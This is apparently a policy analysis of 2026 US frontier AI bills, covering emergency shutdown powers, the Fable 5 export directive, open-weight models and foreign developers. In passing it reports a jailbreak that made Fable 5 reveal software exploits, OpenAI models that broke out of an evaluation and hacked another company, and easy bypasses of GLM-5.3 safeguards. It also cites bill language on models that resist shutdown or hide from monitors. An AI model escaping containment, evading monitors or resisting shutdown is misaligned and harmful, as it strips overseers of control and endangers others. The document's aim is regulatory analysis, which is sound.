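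The June draft prohibited employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing people for lawfully reporting a violation. It protected independent contractors as well as employees. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the remedies for employees: their old jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs.

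ARI objected in July that the FRONTIER Act "fails to provide any avenue for whistleblowers to report a violation". This is largely right, but the bill would let members of the public, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. For example, an engineer who knew that their lab had hidden a theft of model weights could use this channel.

The channel would not help an engineer who knew that the lab had skipped tests it promised in its framework, unless skipping them had also led to an incident. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. If the lab identified and fired the engineer, the bill would provide no remedy.

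Other laws fill part of the gap. According to Mondaq, California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to set up internal reporting channels for them. California's general labor law also protects employees who report a suspected breach of federal or state law. The FRONTIER Act limits state law but does not appear to displace either protection. Contractors and people who work in other states may have much weaker protection.

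The sponsors may have left whistleblower protection to a separate bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Obernolte sponsored a version in the House. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, employees who reported breaches of it would have no new federal protection. Restoring the June section would be simple. Anthropic's framework also has useful provisions for anonymous internal reporting channels and a ban on contracts that restrict employees from reporting to the authorities.

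### The Under Secretary and CAISI

The FRONTIER Act creates the office of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions section. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. A later proposal would set up an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official. Confirmation would let senators question a nominee about their expertise and ties to AI companies before they gained power over the industry. But it could leave the post empty for months, and it would not stop a president from dismissing the official later.

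The 180-day deadline would run from enactment, not from the Under Secretary's appointment, so it would start before the office had any staff. It covers the rules on safety frameworks and IVO licensing, the reporting channels, and the rules on what counts as an important change to a model or framework. Federal agencies often take more than a year to issue a major rule because they must publish a proposal and consider public comments. If the rules were late, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks after a year, perhaps without knowing the minimum requirements.

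Once the system was running, the Under Secretary could manage the number of documents. If ten developers were large and five of those were very large, the office would receive at least 10 compliance audits, 40 summaries of internal risk and 10 IVO assessments a year, or slightly more than one document a week. Hiring experts who could judge the IVOs' tests would be harder, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay such experts.

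The June draft dealt with this problem and the July bill does not:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | CAISI | New Under Secretary |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None specified |
| Fees from IVOs | Yes | No |
| Fees from large developers | Yes | Only to cover the cost of registration |
| Special pay for technical experts | Yes | No |
| Role for CAISI | Licenses IVOs, evaluates AI systems | Not mentioned |

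Congress could still fund the Under Secretary through a separate spending bill. Even the June draft only authorized $100 million, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July bill's duties have no expiry date, which is an advantage for an agency that must build up expertise. According to DLA Piper, the June draft's transparency and verification sections would have lapsed after three years.

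Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, the department's testing center, and the June draft would have established it in law, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. Without that legal basis, a future secretary could close or reorganize it without asking Congress. The FRONTIER Act neither protects CAISI nor requires the Under Secretary to use it, so the government could end up with one office with the legal powers and another with much of the testing experience.

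OpenAI's plan depends heavily on CAISI. Developers would not have to wait for a late test, so Khan concludes that the testing requirement would constrain them only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An administration could weaken the rule without changing the statute by cutting the center's budget.

Khan also questions whether private assessors are necessary, because with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster than building a new private industry, and more independent. This is a good reason to give CAISI a permanent role even if Congress keeps the IVOs, because the government could then check private assessments against its own.

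Fees on AI labs could fund the agency. If five labs split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, which Anthropic earns in less than three hours. Congress should set the fees by statute and make them compulsory, so that a lab could not pressure the agency by threatening to withhold its money.

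## Orders to block, suspend or shut down a model

A government can refuse to let a developer release a model, suspend a model in an emergency, or restrict a model already in use if its safeguards prove inadequate. A refusal takes effect before anyone depends on the model, but every release, even a harmless one, has to wait for a decision. An emergency order affects only the model it names and works only if officials notice the danger in time. Restricting a model in use causes the most disruption, because customers may have built products on it.

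### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

The US government stopped two released models in June 2026 without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

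The reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5, the general-use model, identify software security flaws and show how to exploit them. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it.

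Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected that other models on the market posed the same risks and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The legal basis was export control, the law that restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's description of an "export control directive" but cites no statute or regulation. Under the usual export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which would explain why the directive extended to Anthropic's staff. The main statute behind those rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from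 the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court.

Export control was poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the directive itself did not restrict Americans' access. It also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week earlier, a White House memorandum had said that no company should be able to switch off an AI system on which American forces depend.

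The department lifted the controls later in June and Anthropic restored both models, so the shutdown lasted 18 days at most. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days. Their letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating models needs a statute.

### Approval before release

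In September 2026, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which they had introduced a year earlier (Solender links to the text). The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release an advanced system, even as open source, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

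Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the evaluation program would send the developer a report on the risks it found in a model. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model, however bad the report was. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which supports the bill, also describes its main requirement as disclosure. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) puts the threshold at 10^26 operations and describes the fine as a penalty for operating without government clearance, although the bill does not require a model to pass an evaluation.

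The Energy Department might still be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. The ban would also take effect immediately, so for up to 90 days developers would have to join a program that might not exist yet. Congress could fix both problems by setting a time limit for each test and starting the ban when the program opens.

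The bill's larger purpose is to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Other plans would let the government refuse to allow a model's release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any release of an advanced model. In the Senate talks, negotiators discussed letting the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Two days after Stan's report, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

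Anthropic argued in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government's power to block or deter dangerous releases should go beyond both current law and the existing proposals in Congress. Its framework offers lawmakers a menu of options. In the fullest version, an agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
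- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the company's models, with their safeguards on, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Most of the situations on the list concern missing or unreliable evidence, so the agency would often not have to prove that a model was dangerous. This is a sensible response to weak testing methods, because uncertainty counts against the developer. But Anthropic weakens the proposal by letting lawmakers "mix and match" remedies and safeguards. Congress could adopt the fines, leave out the power to block a release, and still claim to have followed the framework.

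Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that the main check should come at release. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so testers will be under pressure to rush any test required before release. Toner would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company had released them.

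Regular assessments would reduce the rush, but a model whose weights the developer plans to publish would still need approval before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Approval does not address problems found after release. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak when the model was already on the market, so a government that could only refuse releases would have had no power to respond.

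### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require a covered company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down completely. When the bill was introduced, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

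The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, somewhat less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price of computing halved, the number of operations needed to reach the threshold would automatically double. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

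CISA would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown. It would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions are useful because a hospital or power company may depend on the model that the government wants to stop.

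The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a model blocked, suspended or shut down after a "covered incident". The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or a forensic review. Without the preservation requirement, a company could delete the faulty model before investigators found out what went wrong.

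The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Lieu, 2026), describes the power as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". An incident counts, even if it hurts no one, when a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Other unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

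The definition may leave out the event that prompted the bill. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said that its models broke out in July during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that a model that attacks another company is no longer in a test. The bill supports this argument for red-teaming, which must take place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". One of the two models was also unreleased, so it had no customers or revenue and might not be covered at all. Congress could specify that the exclusion ends once a model reaches a system outside the test.

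### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only part of its use. For example, it could bar unverified customers from using a model's hacking abilities until the developer repaired a safeguard.

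The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to be heard and to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip these steps but must give written reasons with the order and promptly afterward offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

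The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model, including one that has only been slightly fine-tuned and renamed, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must give it all the information behind the order and must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The table shows the longest possible timetable, for a developer that waits until the last day to ask:

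| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

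A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day must receive a decision by day 30, and the provisional order then lapses within a week. The Secretary cannot extend an order by stalling, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided. The Secretary also cannot issue repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding based on the facts each time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

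Except for certain constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so the judge would not make a new assessment of how dangerous the model was.

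Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For Anthropic, a single continuing violation would cost about 5 percent of revenue. Prison terms and court orders are more likely to secure compliance. Anyone who willfully breaks an order faces up to 10 years in prison. Once the government shows a violation, a court must order compliance, without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

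| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Harm required | None, if the model hides its actions, resists shutdown or escapes control | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
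| Time limit on the order | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | Petition within 48 hours; a decision is due in five days | Hearing request within 10 days; a decision is due in 30 |
| Court review | Petition within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, apart from certain constitutional claims |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

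The Kill Switch Act has the better route to court, but its orders need an expiry date. Under the current text, a company could repair its model and still have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect well before most of its other measures. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary would probably have to judge emergencies with little of the information those measures are meant to produce.

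### What the plans would have changed in June

If section 8 had been law in June, Commerce would have had to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and describe where it came from. To set a 90-minute deadline, it would have had to explain in writing why Anthropic could not have more time to repair the safeguard. Anthropic could have demanded the Amazon evidence that the Secretary relied on. The order would not have been published while it was provisional, but the decision to lift it would have been published with the reasons.

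Anthropic's argument that rival models were just as risky would have mattered little in deciding whether the risk was catastrophic, because the bill's exclusion for public information does not cover information that other foundation models provide. Commerce would still have had to link the jailbreak to a single incident large enough to meet the bill's definition.

The case would probably not have reached a judge under Section 8. The shutdown ended within 18 days, and Commerce would not have needed to issue a final order in that time. Without one, no court could have decided whether the provisional order was justified.

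The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law to issue an order on that ground, the developer could sue at once. Had this clause been in force in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export directive was unenforceable.

Commerce could have answered that it acted to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners, not because a catastrophe was near. The clause covers orders based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophe, so a court could question the official explanation. But an administration might avoid all of section 8's deadlines and hearings by describing a danger as less serious. Congress could close this loophole by extending the clause to any order that stops Americans from using a model because of its dangerous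 capabilities, while leaving ordinary export controls in place.

The other plans would have changed less, or changed different things:

- The Hawley–Blumenthal program would have tested Fable 5 against expert jailbreaking and might have found the weakness first. It could not have made Anthropic fix it or withdraw the model.
- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the discovery of a jailbreak would not have been a covered incident. Homeland Security could not have acted on it, but nothing in the act would have stopped Commerce from using export controls.
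- Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, a warning from Amazon would not have been enough. The agency would have needed one of the four listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and would have had to go to court.
- The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, once in place inside the companies, could have checked Amazon's claim with Anthropic's engineers before anyone switched off the models.

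### Whether "imminent" comes too late

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to very large harms. In July, OpenAI's models hacked another company, but the attack killed no one and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could have suspended the models only by finding that far worse harm might follow.

Waiting for clear signs of disaster can also make an order useless. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, suspending the original does not stop the copy. A group could spend months developing a biological weapon before anyone else noticed.

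The bill's definition may be looser than the word "imminent" suggests. Lori Trahan's office summarizes it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. If a model has a weak filter for questions about pathogens today, the risk of an attack already exists, even if the attack would take two years to prepare. On that reading, the Secretary could act early, and "imminent" would add almost nothing to the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk. A court might instead give the word its usual meaning and require the disaster itself to be close.

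Congress should settle this, because a wrong decision is expensive in either direction. Suppose one model earns a third of Anthropic's revenue, or about $62 million a day. Suspending it for the full 45 days would cost $2.8 billion in sales. Some customers would switch to rivals, so the loss to the economy could be smaller, but others would lose work worth more than they pay. If $2.8 billion is roughly right, a full suspension makes sense when

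*p* × *L* > $2.8 billion,

where *L* is the loss from the disaster and *p* is how much the suspension reduces its probability.

Fully suspending a model would not be worth it to prevent a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion in damage, even if the suspension were certain to work. It would be worth it for a pandemic that would kill a million people, a loss of $13 trillion, if it reduced the probability of the pandemic by more than about 1 in 4,700. Officials should therefore be ready to act on quite weak evidence of a biological danger but restrict only the relevant capability for most cyber dangers, a distinction that a single test of imminence does not make.

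The best answer to the objection is a separate power, such as the corrective orders in Trahan's November revision, to deal with dangers that are serious but not urgent. Emergency orders would then be for cases where a repair would take too long. The Secretary may also hear of such cases late, since an IVO's duty to refer imminent risks applies only to the very largest developers.

### Political favoritism

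The opposite objection is that officials would use a blocking power to punish companies they dislike and protect those they favor. Just Security describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials in the current administration pick favorites for personal and political reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June directive a significant escalation in the politicization of AI.

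The directive shows how this could happen even if every official acts in good faith. Amazon sells its own AI models and could take its concerns directly to a cabinet secretary. A small company or a university researcher who found the same flaw in an Amazon model would probably have had more trouble getting attention. Adam Gleave, head of the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc" and that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weakness, stopping only Anthropic's did little for security and helped its competitors.

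This is a good argument against an unlimited power, but not against having a statute. The government has already shown that it will stop a model without such a statute, and its export directive came with fewer protections than section 8 would require. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for encouraging the intervention through "fear mongering". But two days before the directive, Amodei had proposed a power that depended on independent testing, and the government did not use such testing.

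Section 8's main protections against abuse are written reasons, expiry dates, notice to Congress and the government's burden of proof. Several of them are weaker than they look:

- The Secretary hears the developer's challenge to the Secretary's own order, or chooses the officer who does.
- The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists this consultation among the many duties of an office that the bill hardly sets up.
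- A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk. A Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment.
- The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It is less clear that a company could argue, before a final order, that a particular order punished it for its political views.

Anthropic's framework has the most direct protection against favoritism. The agency would have to hold all equally capable models to the same standard, and it could not favor or penalize a developer for reasons unrelated to the developer's safety record or its models' dangerous capabilities. Section 8 has no such rule. A court reviewing a final order might find it arbitrary to stop one model and leave an equally dangerous rival alone, but by then the company's model could already have been offline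 for six weeks.

The framework would also require the agency to act through lawsuits, but in an emergency it could impose a temporary measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is better than section 8's ban on early review. Judges are not experts in AI and would often have to rely on the government's technical evidence, but they can tell whether officials have any evidence and have treated competitors alike.

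Congress could keep the 45-day provisional order and let a developer ask the court to review it after the first 10 days. The order would remain in force until the judge decides. The written order should also state whether other models have the same dangerous capability and, if they do, why the Secretary has not restricted them.

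## Open-weight models and foreign developers

The White House's voluntary review of new models deliberately excludes open-weight ones. President Trump created the review by executive order on 2 June 2026, and officials completed its framework of detailed rules in August. The framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download.

### The White House review

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but held back over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the signed version "voluntary in form" but points to its institutional backing, including classified tests that the National Security Agency runs.

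高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains how the review is meant to work:

- The government uses the classified tests, which concern advanced cyber capabilities, to decide whether a model qualifies.
- The developer chooses whether to submit the model.
- Federal agencies and selected "trusted partners" get secure access to it for up to 30 days before the public does.

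A bad result has no legal effect. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the White House's framework for evaluating AI models covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". The White House showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

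Keeping the rules secret favors the companies that have seen them, because a small lab cannot tell whether its next model will qualify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Trahan, quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

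Companies comply because they want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. They also have reason to fear refusing. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, with officials approving customers one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

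That pressure works on companies that need the US government's approval, but it has little effect on Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models. "China doesn't care about that," the same source told Axios. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. He described the framework as a way for companies to cooperate before release and said limits on Chinese models were the subject of separate negotiations.

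Hoefer is right about foreign models, but the reply does not justify exempting American ones. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after release, when the government could do little about them anyway. Before release, an American open-weight model is as easy to review as a closed one. Amazon could have submitted its open model Ergo for review before releasing it on 1 December, just as OpenAI submits a closed model.

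The White House's priorities led to the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an administration trying to reduce security risks without losing the technology race to China. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the vetting to open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

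### Open weights under the bills

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must produce the same transparency report as one that sells access. Amazon is large enough for the top tier, so if Ergo took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company would also need a safety framework, an audit and an IVO.

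But several of the bill's protections assume that the developer keeps control of the model:

- The security measures in a safety framework need to protect only nonpublic weights.
- A developer must report incidents it learns about, but it has no logs from copies that run on other people's machines.
- An IVO can recommend a better filter, but the developer can add it only to its own service and to future releases.

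The timing of IVO reports is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones, because a bad report may arrive up to six months after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Congress could require an IVO to assess a very large developer's model before the developer publishes the weights. The IVO should test a version without safeguards, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards.

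An emergency order would also be much less effective against an open model. Section 8 restricts what "a frontier developer" does with a model, and a criminal or small business with a downloaded copy is not normally a frontier developer. An American cloud company that downloaded the weights and sold access to the model could argue that the order did not bind it because it was not acting together with the developer.

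The order could still close the developer's own service and stop the developer from releasing updates. A website that distributes the weights on the developer's behalf would probably have to take them down. That would make the model harder for casual users to find, but anyone who had planned an attack could keep using a copy they already had. Congress could make orders also bind companies that host a suspended model, which would at least remove the model from commercial services.

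The other plans differ mainly in whether they apply before or after a model's release. The MONITOR Act's license and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would both apply before release, while the developer still had the only copy of the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to open models because a company cannot shut a model down completely once other people have the weights. The bill's revenue test would also exempt a new open model at release. If a paid version later earned enough to meet the test, the developer would have to provide a switch that it could no longer build.

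### Foreign developers in American courts

The FRONTIER Act applies to an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. In American law, foreign commerce is trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese lab that sells access to American customers almost certainly takes part in it. The argument is weaker for a lab that posts free weights online and sells nothing to Americans.

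Even if a foreign lab qualifies, the duties may not apply to what it does abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. A court might therefore require a Chinese lab to publish a report when it offers a model to Americans, but refuse to apply the duties to how the lab trains or uses the model in Beijing. Congress could avoid the dispute by applying the duties to every frontier model available in the United States, wherever the developer trained it.

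The bill's spending test may also favor foreign labs. It counts AI spending only if it is made "in interstate or foreign commerce". A salary that a Beijing lab pays to an engineer in Beijing arguably doesn't qualify. If so, a lab could spend several billion dollars inside China and remain in the lowest tier.

Suppose a Chinese lab with no American office, customers or bank account publishes the weights of a frontier model without the required report. The Attorney General could sue, but would first have to show that the lab has enough connection with the United States for a court to have authority over it. In 2025 the Supreme Court gave Congress more room to bring foreign defendants into federal court, but the bill has no clause extending the courts' authority in this way. The government would then have to deliver the court papers, normally through the Chinese authorities under a treaty that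 lets them refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security.

If the lab ignored the case, the judge could order it to pay up to $1 million a day. The government could seize property in the United States, but this lab has none, and courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines. The fine would therefore cost the lab nothing. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in the United States, would have more to lose.

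An emergency order against the lab might never take effect, because it does so "upon service on the frontier developer" and the bill does not explain how to serve a developer abroad. Prison terms for violating the order would also be hard to impose, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Congress could allow service by email and require foreign developers to name an American agent before they do business in the United States.

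The bill might even weaken existing government powers, because section 8 bars the use of other laws against an imminent catastrophic risk and makes no exception for foreign companies. If the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to a Chinese lab because of such a risk, the lab could sue in Washington and argue that the block was unenforceable. Officials could cite espionage or military use instead, but an exception for foreign developers would be more reliable.

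The table compares how far the review and the bill reach:

| Developer and model | White House review | FRONTIER Act duties | Effect of an emergency order after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lab, closed model | Voluntary | Enforceable | Can stop all use |
| American lab, open weights | Exempt | Enforceable | Stops the lab's own service, but not existing copies |
| Foreign lab, closed model with American customers | Aimed at American developers | Probably apply; enforceable against American assets | Could cut off American customers |
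| Foreign lab, open weights, no American assets | Exempt | Uncertain, and almost unenforceable | Very little |

### How far open models trail closed ones

A plan that binds only closed American labs can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the best open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

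Researchers who measure models' cyber skills find a larger gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

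| What researchers measured | Open model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Most capable open models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |

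The gap grows by one day each day until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between an open model and the best model inside a lab may be longer.

An open-weight model can gain dangerous capabilities only months after another developer restricts access to a model that has them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong capabilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between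 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

Fasano and colleagues published these results through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

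The months before an open model caught up were still useful. The defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how long the defense takes. Suppose open models reach a dangerous capability six months after closed ones. A software company that needs four months to repair its products would finish two months early, but a health system that needs two years to prepare for a new kind of biological attack would be exposed for 18 months.

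Reviews can also shorten the delay between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one. If a 30-day review postponed every closed release but no open one, a 93-day gap would fall to 63 days. The reduction might be smaller, because some open developers train on the outputs of closed models and would have to wait for those models to be released.

Rules for closed American labs can also help governments prepare for open models, because dangerous capabilities usually appear in those labs first. A government that finds a new hacking skill in a closed model can expect an open model to have it within several months. In the meantime, it can warn hospitals, banks and software companies, even if it has no power over the lab that will publish the open model.

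### Chips, hosting and procurement

The government has other ways to slow foreign developers or to keep their models out of American businesses. Several of them came up inside the Trump administration before the summer of 2026, according to PPC Land, which summarizes reporting by Axios:

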